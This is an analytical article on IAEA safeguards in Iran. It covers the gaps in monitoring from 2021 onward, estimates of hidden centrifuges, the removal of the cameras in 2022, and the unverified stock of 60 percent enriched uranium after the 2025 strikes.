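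The same method would have been almost perfect for uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which Iran made at 0.56 kg a day both late in the earlier quarter and in the next. But inspectors could not have told the good estimate from the bad one by extrapolation alone. They would have had to know whether the operator had changed anything, which is hard to find out without access. At Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain, Iran was at that time also fitting new pipework that would let it switch centrifuges more easily between 5 and 20 percent. When a plant is easier to reconfigure, inspectors can learn less from its present layout about what it was doing three months ago.

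### Equipment that no balance covers

The rotor is the tube inside a centrifuge that spins uranium gas, and bellows are flexible joints between sections of rotor. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, manufacturers can make both from carbon fibre, aluminium or special steels. These materials have other uses, and no safeguards agreement requires a state to account for them by the gram. If a workshop buys a tonne of carbon fibre, nobody can infer how many rotors it made. Inspectors can make that kind of inference for uranium because all the feed must end up in product, waste or pipework.

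Under the 2015 nuclear deal the Agency got round this by watching the machines that make the parts. When the watching stops, the best that inspectors can do is set an upper limit. If they knew the number of centrifuges at the start, then

$$H_{\max} = C \times T - S$$

where $C$ is the number of machines the workshops can make in a month, $T$ is the length of the gap in months, $S$ is the number of new machines that inspectors later see, and $H_{\max}$ is the most that could be hidden.

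In a hypothetical example, workshops can make 200 centrifuges a month, the gap lasts 12 months, and inspectors then find 1,500 new machines installed in declared plants. The workshops could have made at most 2,400 machines during the gap, so at most 900 are somewhere else. The five centrifuge cascades (groups of machines piped together) in one unit at Fordow held up to 870 of Iran's IR-6 machines. A hidden plant could therefore be about the size of that unit, but there may be no hidden plant at all, because 900 is an upper limit and not an estimate of the likely number.

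The table extends the example to gaps of other lengths, assuming that inspectors later see 125 new machines for every month they were away. The last column repeats the calculation for workshops that can make 300 a month.

| Gap | Most that could be made at 200 a month | Seen later | Most that could be hidden | The same at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200 | 125 | 75 | 175 |
| 6 months | 1,200 | 750 | 450 | 1,050 |
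| 12 months | 2,400 | 1,500 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 24 months | 4,800 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |

*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge* made confidence depend partly on elapsed time. For equipment, the number of machines that could have been hidden grows in proportion to the length of the gap. So does any error in the estimate of monthly production capacity. A disagreement over 100 machines a month becomes a disagreement over 2,400 after two years.

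The ceiling also stays the same when monitoring resumes. If cameras return after 12 months, inspectors can keep it from rising above 900, but they can lower it only by finding machines or proving that the workshops made fewer. A uranium stock is different because one thorough recount removes the uncertainty about how much is there.

Breakages add to the uncertainty. Centrifuges crash, and some of the 900 may be scrap, but inspectors can subtract only the broken machines they have seen. After the April 2021 explosion at Natanz, Iran replaced ruined machines with others from storage. Albright and colleagues noted that the number taken from storage would have been concrete evidence of how many the explosion had destroyed, and that the Agency did not have it because Iran had been withholding the monitoring data since February.

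Capacity is the least certain number in the formula. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, tried to estimate it in *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022). It estimated that a new Iranian site could assemble a few to several hundred centrifuges a year, based on a video of the site and the rate at which Iran had been installing advanced machines. It put the capacity of an earlier, larger site at several thousand a year. Over three years without monitoring, Iran could add at most 900 machines at a rate of 300 a year, for example, or at most 9,000 at a rate of 3,000 a year.

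The rate of installation is also a doubtful guide to capacity, because using it partly assumes that no machines are being diverted, which is what the estimate is supposed to test. If a workshop were sending half its output to a secret site, the declared plants would fill up more slowly, and an analyst using that rate would underestimate both capacity and the maximum number of hidden machines. A safer method would work from the slowest step in manufacturing, such as winding rotors, but that requires knowing about every workshop that can do it.

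By 2025 inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at Iran's declared plants, but they did not know how many Iran had made. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) put the installed total at about 20,600. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) describes inspectors at Fordow in 2024 watching trucks bring in advanced centrifuges. Iran had announced that it would install hundreds more there, but according to an official familiar with the monitoring, the inspectors had no idea where the machines came from. They could count each machine once it arrived, but its arrival was also evidence that Iran had a supply of finished machines somewhere the Agency had not been monitoring.

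A hidden centrifuge still needs feed, electricity and a building, so an upper limit on the number of machines is not an upper limit on weapons material. The limit on machines matters mostly in combination with the gap in the yellowcake accounting.

### How long is too long

When inspectors lose access, the gap in the record begins only once the cameras' memory cards fill up or their batteries run down. For the equipment in Iran, that took about three months. After that, activity goes unrecorded, and inspectors have to estimate how much could have happened.

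The amount of material produced unobserved during a gap is roughly the production rate multiplied by the length of the gap. The IAEA had to estimate production over one such gap, a short one, after the June 2025 attacks on Iran. Inspectors had last visited the two plants making 60 percent enriched uranium on 10 and 11 June, and the attacks began on 13 June. The IAEA used Iran's declarations, its own recent verification and the plants' past performance to estimate the 60 percent stock on 13 June at 440.9 kg. That was 32.3 kg more than on 17 May, an increase of about 1.2 kg a day, or less than 4 kg over three days. Even if the estimate for those days were wrong by its full amount, the error would be less than a tenth of the 42 kg that make a significant quantity at that enrichment.

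At 1.2 kg a day, unseen production would reach 42 kg in 35 days and about 440 kg in a year, as much as the whole stock. The same method of estimating, though harmless for a three-day gap, would therefore be worthless for a twelve-month one.

How long a gap can be tolerated also depends heavily on the plant's production rate. In the summer of 2021 Iran was making 0.077 kg of 60 percent uranium a day, and at that rate it would have needed about 18 months to produce 42 kg. Four years later it needed five weeks, so a two-month lapse that would have been a nuisance in 2021 had become a serious loss. The rate can also rise suddenly. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, recalls that in November 2024 Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent uranium. Inspectors who lost access just before such an increase and extrapolated from the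 old rate would think Iran needed four times as long to produce a given amount as it did.

Material that already exists sets a different limit, because a state can divert it without producing anything. Inspectors can recount a stock after a gap of any length, but if they do so after the conversion time has passed, other governments have no time to react. For low-enriched uranium the conversion time is at least three months, so if inspectors return to a store after two months and find a cylinder missing, there is probably still time to act. For unirradiated HEU it is a few weeks at most, so a recount after two months would be just as accurate but possibly weeks too late.

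Governments often use a different measure, breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon takes longer. According to Reuters, the 2015 deal aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. Albright and colleagues put the worst case in September 2021 at one month, and by June 2025 Reuters wrote that it had "all but evaporated". A two-month lapse in monitoring would have left governments most of a year to respond under the original deal, but by the autumn of 2021 it was longer than the worst-case breakout time.

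These calculations don't give a precise cut-off, because any such limit depends on assumptions about how fast the state could have worked. In June 2022 the Agency gave three to four weeks as its limit for restoring the Iranian record, which is of the same order as these estimates.

### Can records and intelligence fill the hole?

The most serious objection to calling a gap permanent is that operators keep records whether or not inspectors are present. A plant has a ledger of its uranium, backed by weighing slips, laboratory results, instrument calibrations, shipping papers and logs of how the equipment ran. One entry is easy to falsify, but it takes a lot of work to falsify a year of entries so that the weights agree with the laboratory results and the running hours agree with the output, and auditors are good at finding the mistakes.

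Rauf, the Agency's former head of verification and security policy, points out that from late May and early June 2025 it also has its own accurate count of Iran's tagged uranium cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment. An operator who misstated the stock as it stood then would contradict figures the Agency already has. Rauf still expects that concerns might persist about whether Iran's declarations are correct and complete, partly because inspectors would have to work through debris in which records, equipment and nuclear material are mixed together.

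The objection works well for that stock but much less well for what happened afterwards. In the example of the 440 kg store, someone who secretly made 50 kg and removed it would record neither event, so the books would balance and a recount would match them. An honest operator and a competent cheat would both have consistent books, so finding consistent books changes the odds only to the extent that a cheat might have been careless. The IAEA glossary's list of concealment methods includes understating production, presenting false operating data, and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Borrowing would defeat even a recount unless inspectors checked both places at the same time.

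Intelligence is useful because it does not come from the operator. It can reveal that something exists, such as a new tunnel or a purchase of carbon fibre, and one such discovery can be more valuable than a year of ledgers. It is less useful for determining quantities. After the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA used commercial satellite images to identify which buildings had been hit, but it reported that the status of the nuclear material inside the enrichment plants was "not known to the Agency". Images taken from above could not show how many kilograms were in the cylinders, or whether the cylinders were still there.

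Governments may privately have better information, though there are signs that it is limited. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the US State Department has offered a 20 million dollar reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests its existing sources are incomplete. Iran complained that the offer could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi had to write to assure Tehran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

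Records fill a gap in monitoring when a second party has kept its own set. When one country sells uranium to another, both measure and report the shipment, so a buyer who wanted to hide a delivery would need the seller's help. Transfers within a single country usually have no such second record. Iran's yellowcake, centrifuges and enriched uranium mostly passed between Iranian organisations, so nearly every record for the years without monitoring would come from Iran.

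## Iran, 2021–2022: from sealed recordings to removed cameras

A second set of records exists for part of that time. Between February 2021 and June 2022, the Agency's own cameras kept recording in Iran's centrifuge workshops and at other sites. The recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and the Agency could not view them. The two sides meant to open them once the JCPOA was working again, but that never happened. In June 2022 Iran made the Agency remove the cameras.

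### The understanding of February 2021

Iran broke the JCPOA's limits for almost two years before it restricted monitoring. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later Iran began to drop its own commitments step by step, arguing that two paragraphs of the deal gave it the right to do so. In January 2020 it announced that it would accept no more operational restrictions but would keep cooperating with the IAEA as before. Inspectors could therefore describe each breach in detail. In its report of 23 February 2021 the IAEA could still state, for example, that Iran had taken 97 old centrifuges out of storage since November to replace failed ones.

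Parliament changed this with a law called the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests. As its title suggests, the law was meant to use the nuclear programme, including access to it, as leverage over sanctions. On 15 February 2021 Iran wrote to the IAEA that from 23 February it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures", including the additional protocol and the monitoring of yellowcake, enrichment and the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

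Grossi replied the next day that one item on the list, Modified Code 3.1, was not voluntary. It requires a state to tell the Agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. It is part of the arrangements under Iran's safeguards agreement, and Iran cannot suspend it alone. Grossi made no such legal claim about the other items. The Agency described the equipment at stake as going beyond what it needed under the safeguards agreement, so the two sides broadly agreed that the agreement did not require the cameras.

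Grossi then flew to Tehran, where he and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, reached a compromise two days before the deadline. Under the IAEA's *Joint statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran would keep applying its safeguards agreement in full, and the Agency would continue "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months. In practice, the equipment kept running, inspectors could service it, and the storage media stayed in Iran under seal.

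This preserved evidence but gave the Agency no current knowledge. From 23 February, inspectors no longer knew how many rotors Iran was making. If the deal was restored, Iran would have to declare what it had made since then, and the Agency could compare the declaration with the recordings. Iran would have to write the declaration without reviewing the footage, so a false one would be risky.

The arrangement also had weaknesses that ordinary camera monitoring does not. Because nobody was looking at the pictures, a camera fault or anything that might raise questions would stay hidden, perhaps for years. Above all, the recordings were useful only if Iran handed them over, and it tied the handover to a political event that it did not fully control. In April 2022, according to Tasnim News Agency's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*, Iran's acting envoy repeated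 that the Agency would see none of the recordings until the JCPOA was fully back in force.

Grossi probably could not have gotten better terms, though. The law was about to end the monitoring altogether, so without a deal there would have been no recordings.

The arrangement began to break down within months. On 24 May 2021 Grossi and Salehi agreed to keep the equipment running for one more month, but four days later Iran wrote that the understanding had expired and that it had merely decided not to erase the data for up to a month. After 24 June Iran stopped answering letters about the arrangement, and the IAEA had only informal indications that its equipment was still working.

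The equipment was due for its three-month servicing around 24 August. Inspectors got in on 20 September, nearly four weeks late, after Grossi returned to Tehran and agreed a second statement with Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami. From then on the storage media carried the seals of both sides, so neither could open them without the other knowing. The Agency had to look at the data to find out whether the cameras had recorded through those four weeks. In September 2021 Albright and colleagues already thought serious gaps had probably opened, particularly in the record of centrifuge manufacturing.

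### The Karaj workshop

There was certainly a gap in monitoring at the TESA complex at Karaj, near Tehran, which had a workshop that made rotor tubes and bellows. The Agency had four cameras there. On 23 June 2021 an explosion damaged the site. Iran called it sabotage, blamed Israel, and then removed the cameras.

The IAEA asked in July and again in August to see the cameras. On 4 September Iran showed inspectors the remains at the premises of its atomic energy organisation. The IAEA reported that one camera was destroyed and another severely damaged, while the other two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media unexamined, as the understanding required. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains.

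Eslami argued that the removed cameras were unnecessary because the other parties to the JCPOA were not keeping to it, according to *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras*, which summarizes the report by Karimi and Debre (2021). Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* reports that an unnamed Iranian official insisted the attack had destroyed the missing storage device. This is possible, since a blast that wrecks a camera can wreck its memory too. But Grossi doubted that the device could simply have vanished and called its disappearance "very strange", according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Nobody outside Iran can establish what happened to it.

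The dispute over the device may have drawn more attention than it deserved. The device should have held at least a month of pictures, since inspectors could not have changed the memory cards after 24 May, but the time without any cameras afterwards was much longer. When inspectors serviced their equipment elsewhere in Iran from 20 to 22 September, Iran kept them out of Karaj, and on 26 September it turned them away at the workshop. The IAEA called the refusal contrary to the agreed terms. Iran's envoy in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that the September agreement did not cover Karaj because the site was "still under security and judicial investigations" (quoted by the news site EA WorldView, 2021).

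Inspectors tried twice more in October, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, which also mentions reports that Iran had restarted production there.

Iran and the IAEA settled the matter on 15 December. The IAEA would give Iran's security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse with inspectors present, presumably so they could rule out that the cameras had played a part in the attack. Iran would let new cameras in before the end of the month. By then the workshop had gone about six months without a camera.

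Iran knew which months had no recordings, so it knew which months to choose if it wanted to understate its output. A declaration about production in March 2021 would have to match pictures that Iran had not reviewed, but there were no pictures to check a declaration about October 2021 at Karaj against. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran had understated its output. A year after the explosion, the IAEA wrote that it was "not certain" that no production had taken place at Karaj before the new cameras went in, and that it could therefore no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor tube and bellows production since February 2021.

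That loss came a year before the cameras were removed. The Agency could still make a weaker check, of whether Iran's future declarations agreed with all the information it did have. A contradiction would expose a false declaration, but agreement would not establish what had happened during the six months at Karaj.

The new cameras did not stay at Karaj for long, because Iran decided to make the parts at Esfahan instead. It later described the move as a relocation to a safer place. The IAEA reported that on 22 January 2022 inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj before removing the cameras, and that two days later they set up cameras in the new Esfahan workshop. Iran then took the sealed machines to a site at Natanz, and the IAEA (2022) confirmed that the seals were still on when they arrived. Inspectors finished installing cameras there on 12 April and only then removed the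 seals, and Iran started the machines the next day.

The record survived this move because the machines were sealed during the weeks when no cameras were on them, and a sealed machine makes no rotors. This was possible because Iran gave notice and let inspectors do their work in the right order, which it had not done the summer before.

### Twenty-seven cameras

A separate dispute led to the removal of the cameras. For some years the Agency had been asking Iran to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared sites, most of them apparently connected with work before 2003. On 30 May 2022 Grossi reported that Iran's explanations were not technically credible. On 8 June the Agency's Board of Governors voted 30 to 2, with three abstentions, for a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate urgently.

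Iran had warned that it would respond, and it began before the vote. On 8 June it wrote to the Agency that the cameras and two other devices "utilized beyond Iran's CSA commitments" (its comprehensive safeguards agreement) would be removed. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Eslami said that the investigation relied on fake documents supplied by Iran's enemies and that the Agency lacked the will to accept accurate answers. His organisation complained that the Agency was ungrateful for Iran's goodwill cooperation and had treated it as a duty, according to Sputnik News' *Iran's Nuclear Agency Turns Off IAEA Cameras* (2022).

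The cameras were voluntary, but the resolution was about undeclared nuclear material, which falls under the binding safeguards agreement. Iran responded by withdrawing the voluntary monitoring and insisted that it was still complying with the Agency's rules, as The Iran Primer notes.

From 9 to 11 June inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the Khondab heavy water plant. They stored the equipment under Agency seals where it had been installed. About 40 other cameras, which the Agency used for its work under the safeguards agreement, would remain, according to the summary of the report in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022).

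On 9 June, while the equipment was still being removed, Grossi told the Board how long he estimated the damage would stay repairable. The IAEA wrote that it "may still be able" to assess whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the existing recordings stayed under seal and the equipment was reinstalled after "no more than three to four weeks". A longer interruption would require much more stringent measures.

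Public accounts usually described the effect of a gap in more absolute terms than the written report did. According to the Arms Control Association, Grossi said that after three to four weeks the gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the deal. The report stated that, because of Karaj, full continuity could not have been restored even if the gap had lasted only two weeks. It described a longer gap as one that ordinary checks could no longer cover, but not as hopeless.

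The Agency published no calculation behind the figure. It probably reflects how the upper limit on unseen production rises as a gap lengthens. If so, the figure is a judgment about when that limit becomes too loose to be useful, and the fourth week marks no sudden change. The figure also served as a warning to diplomats still trying to revive the deal, though that does not make it wrong.

Iran did not put the equipment back. On 7 September the IAEA noted that more than 12 weeks had passed.

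### What the Agency lost and what it kept

The table shows what happened to each part of the record. The second column gives each part's status in February 2021, when the Agency could last verify the whole record.

| | February 2021 | Until June 2022 | After June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and bellows | All declared parts under continuous monitoring | Recordings under seal, with about six months missing at Karaj | No recordings until cameras returned to Esfahan in May 2023 |
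| Centrifuges in storage | Under continuous monitoring | Recordings under seal | No recordings |
| Heavy water | 131.4 tonnes | Plant's output recorded under seal | No recordings |
| Uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) | Production and stock verified | Recordings under seal | No recordings |
| Enriched uranium | 2,967.8 kg | Inspectors measured it after it left the centrifuges | The same, until June 2025 |

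The Agency could not view the sealed recordings, so it already lacked that information for its day-to-day work. Iran also stopped declaring how many rotors and bellows it made, leaving inspectors with neither footage nor production figures.

Heavy water shows how much detail went missing. Reactors that use it can be good producers of plutonium. In the last quarter before the change, the IAEA could account for every movement in Iran's stock, in tonnes:

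$$128.0 + 7.0 - 5.4 - 2.2 + 4.0 = 131.4$$

The plant made 7.0 tonnes of heavy water, and Iran recovered another 4.0 tonnes by purifying contaminated water. Iran shipped 5.4 tonnes abroad and used 2.2 in research, so its stock rose by only 3.4 tonnes. If inspectors one day measure the heavy water in Iran's tanks, they will be able to work out only the net change, not how much was produced, exported, used or recovered.

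Iran told the Agency in 2017 that the plant could make at most 20 tonnes a year, but 7.0 tonnes in a little over three months is a faster rate than that, so inspectors cannot treat the declared capacity as a firm upper limit on production. Satellite images showed roughly when the plant was running, including that parts of it were shut for maintenance in the summer of 2022, but not how much it produced.

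Losing track of ore concentrate was more serious, because the Agency must account for it to rule out undeclared feed for centrifuges. Before February 2021 the Agency could check that all the concentrate went to the conversion plant at Esfahan, which prepares uranium for enrichment. After that it could not, and Iran did not tell the Agency whether it was getting concentrate from other sources.

The Agency lost one more small part of the centrifuge record that summer. In December 2021 inspectors had sealed a flow-forming machine, which shapes metal into tubes and which Iran had once used to make centrifuge parts. While the seals were on, the Agency knew the machine was idle. Inspectors removed them on 29 August 2022 at Iran's request, and the Agency could no longer tell whether the machine was in use.

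Enriched uranium was different because the safeguards agreement covers it. Inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, although they could no longer demand entry on any day they chose. On 31 August 2022 they counted 46 cascades enriching uranium in the main hall at Natanz. They weighed and sampled the product after Iran withdrew it from the process. By then they had verified practically all the uranium Iran had enriched to 60 percent, in the form of 86.8 kg of gas containing about 59 kg of uranium.

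Even so, the Agency's reports became less certain after the change. It had "verified" Iran's total stock of enriched uranium as of 16 February 2021, but it "estimated" the total in each later report. Between annual stocktakings it could not measure the uranium still inside the centrifuges and pipes, so it relied on Iran's figures for that part. The uncertainty was modest and each stocktaking corrected it, so at that time nobody had good grounds to say that the Agency had lost track of the enriched uranium. The Agency continued to inspect it until the attacks of June 2025.

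### From a short gap to a permanent one

In September 2022 the IAEA set out what it would take to repair the gap in its knowledge. Iran would have to hand over all its records, inspectors would need extra powers, including those of the additional protocol, and the IAEA would have to establish whether the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all of this went well, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's declared inventory of centrifuges and heavy water.

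Five days later, on 12 September, Grossi told the Board that the Agency was "not in a position to provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful". The reason he gave was the unexplained uranium at three undeclared locations, not the missing cameras he had just discussed (IAEA, 2022). Until Iran explained the uranium and said where the material or contaminated equipment was now, the Agency could not confirm that Iran's declarations were correct and complete, even with all 27 cameras back in place.

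The Agency had said in its written report of 7 September that the removal of the cameras also had "detrimental implications" for its ability to give the same assurance. The particles pointed to a past failure to declare something, whereas the loss of the cameras made it harder to detect a new undeclared plant.

By November the IAEA had added ore concentrate to the inventories it would struggle to confirm. It could eventually set a new baseline for monitoring, but this would take "considerable time", and its uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted. Because the Agency could not rule out that Iran's activities since June had run at a significantly different level from those it had seen before, it could not simply extrapolate from the recordings.

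In March 2023, Grossi agreed a new joint statement in Tehran, and in May the Agency installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows (IAEA, 2023). The parts had by then gone unrecorded for almost 11 months. The Agency also installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and at the pilot plant at Natanz, where Iran was making its most enriched uranium. The monitors were installed under the safeguards agreement to alert the Agency quickly to changes in enrichment level (Institute for Science and International Security, 2023), and they did not restore the old JCPOA system.

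The two sides described this return differently. Grossi told reporters in June that the work was "going very slow", according to SpaceWar. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had removed 29 cameras and devices and that about 10 were back at Natanz, the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune reported. His total matches the Agency's count of 27 cameras and two instruments. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran* explains that the new cameras could not supply a starting inventory of centrifuge parts, a problem Grossi had already raised.

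A year later the IAEA (2024) was still listing the production and inventory of rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors among the things it could not monitor or verify. By September 2025 Grossi was writing of knowledge that the Agency could not restore, where he had earlier written of challenges and a degree of uncertainty. The recordings from 2021 and 2022 could not have restored that knowledge on their own. Even if Iran had handed over all of them that month in readable form, they would have covered less than 16 of the 55 months since it stopped the voluntary measures.

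## Iran since June 2025: the unverified stock of 60 percent enriched uranium

Inspectors were still visiting Iran's enrichment plants in the week Israel attacked, three years after the JCPOA cameras were removed. Since the attack, no inspector has measured any of the 60 percent enriched uranium.

### What the figure of 440.9 kg covers

Governments and newspapers usually put the stock at 440.9 kg, the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and for the other 8 kg the IAEA relied on Iran's declarations and on how the plants had run before. Eight kilograms is about a week's production at that spring's rate, so it was probably uranium that Iran had made too recently for inspectors to weigh, or that was still inside the centrifuges.

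The figure counts only the uranium, 60 percent of which is uranium-235:

$$440.9 \times 0.60 \approx 265\ \text{kg of uranium-235}$$

$$265 \div 25 \approx 10.6\ \text{significant quantities}$$

The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified contains less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate of the stock on 13 June is very good.

The table gives the same conversion for all the uranium that Iran held as uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use. The Agency reports enrichment as "up to" a certain level, so the last two columns are upper limits.

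| Enrichment | Uranium on 13 June 2025 | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 if it counts as HEU, 0.5 if not |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

The 60 percent material made up about 5 percent of the weight of Iran's enriched uranium but held some 40 percent of the uranium-235. Its share was growing. In the four weeks before the attacks, the 20 percent stock fell by 90.4 kg while the 60 percent stock rose by 32.3 kg. Each change amounts to 18 or 19 kg of uranium-235, so Iran was probably feeding the 20 percent material into centrifuges to make the 60 percent material.

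According to *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. This is the significant-quantity calculation again, rounded down, and a real weapons programme might get more or fewer bombs from the material.

The IAEA repeated the figure of 440.9 kg in report after report because it had no information to update it. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Grossi sent to the Board that June, he wrote that the Agency could not provide any information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts". The more common mistake is to present this figure as current. For instance, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) states that Iran "is believed to have" some 972 pounds (440.9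 kg).

The stock is also not "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in the technical sense, because calculating MUF requires a physical inventory and nobody has taken one. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) fairly describes it as unaccounted for in the ordinary sense.

### How access ended

Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. The Agency suspended inspections on the first day of the attacks, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. The lapse began with the war, and for the first two weeks Iran refused nothing that the Agency was prepared to do.

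On 2 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions were met. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a draft of a new arrangement that Iran sent the Agency in August. Under the draft, the Agency would have to request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. Iran would report on the damaged sites within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would start negotiating how to cooperate there only after that report. Grossi replied the next day that nobody could suspend the safeguards agreement.

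On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo that set out procedures for inspections at all of Iran's declared facilities. Iran also agreed to send a report on the bombed sites and the uranium in them, but never did. On 20 November, after the Board of Governors passed another resolution on Iran, Iran told the Agency that the Cairo agreement was terminated.

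Inspections of undamaged sites continued. Of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the June attacks had damaged eight and left 13 undamaged. Nobody outside Iran knew the condition of the remaining one, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report of 27 February, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran was therefore mostly willing to let the Agency check uranium that was not in dispute, but inspectors had not visited any of the damaged facilities.

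The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. The Agency stopped its inspections for a second time, and Iran has since readmitted inspectors only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

| Period | Eight bombed facilities and the new Isfahan plant | 13 undamaged facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Until 12 June 2025 | Regular inspections, except at the new plant | Regular inspections |
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | None | None |
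| 27 August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | None | 12 visited at least once |
| 28 February to mid-November 2026 | None | Bushehr only |

The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) notes that the two countries have launched no major strikes on nuclear sites since the twelve-day campaign of 2025, although the war that began in February was still going on in November. In March 2026, however, the IAEA saw in satellite images that attacks had damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab. It also saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. It listed no new damage at Isfahan, where Iran had stored much of the 60 percent uranium.

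For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it looked as if inspectors might get to the stock through a political deal. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of Grossi's 13 November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the fullest public account. Donald Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. It left the fate of the accumulated enriched uranium to a final settlement and named dilution on site under IAEA supervision as one method. Inspectors can't supervise the dilution of uranium they have not found and measured, so this would have required a recount. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had halted all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

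Inspectors visited Bushehr in early June, September and October 2026. (The Agency's own reports list more than a dozen inspections in Iran since the 2025 strikes, although JNS reported only one visit.) In October they also began preparing to verify the station's spent fuel before the operator moves it to dry storage, expected in 2027. This routine work is worth doing, but it gives no information about the 60 percent stock, because Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent.

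Iran's conditions for inspections have become harder for the Agency to satisfy. Grossi said at a press conference on 18 November that the Cairo agreement had dealt with practical worries such as site safety and contamination, but that Iran now said inspectors could not return without a wider political agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*, 2026). Iran, Russia and China argued in a joint statement that week that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

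### What satellites show

The Agency has followed the bombed sites mostly through commercial satellite images, which are good for assessing buildings. The IAEA concluded from them that the June 2025 attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and it saw signs of direct hits on the underground halls of the main plant. The centrifuges at Fordow are inside a mountain, so the Agency could only say that it expected "very significant damage" there.

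On 6 February 2026 the Agency wrote to Iran that it had seen images of vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan). Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent there, on behalf of four of its declared facilities. The Agency asked to come and verify it. Iran answered the same day that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and that normal inspections were untenable. The Agency's account of the exchange includes no Iranian explanation of the vehicles.

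The activity at the entrances has too many possible explanations to establish its purpose. Crews might have been clearing rubble to reach the uranium, driving the uranium away, bringing in earth to block the entrances against another attack, which came three weeks later, or repairing something unrelated. The IAEA also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, and wrote that without access it could not confirm the "nature and purpose" of any of it.

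A rough calculation shows how little such a sighting should change anyone's mind. Suppose that if Iran were removing uranium from the tunnels, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing regular traffic at the entrance, and that if it were not, there would still be a 70 percent chance, because a bombed site needs vehicles anyway. Someone who had thought removal 20 percent likely should then think it

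$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 24\ \text{percent}$$

likely. The inputs are invented, but any plausible ones give a small shift. To get a large one, the Agency would need to see something that removal produces and repair work does not.

A satellite would also have to pass overhead at the right moment. If loading a truck takes two hours and a usable image comes once a day, the chance of capturing the loading is about 1 in 12.

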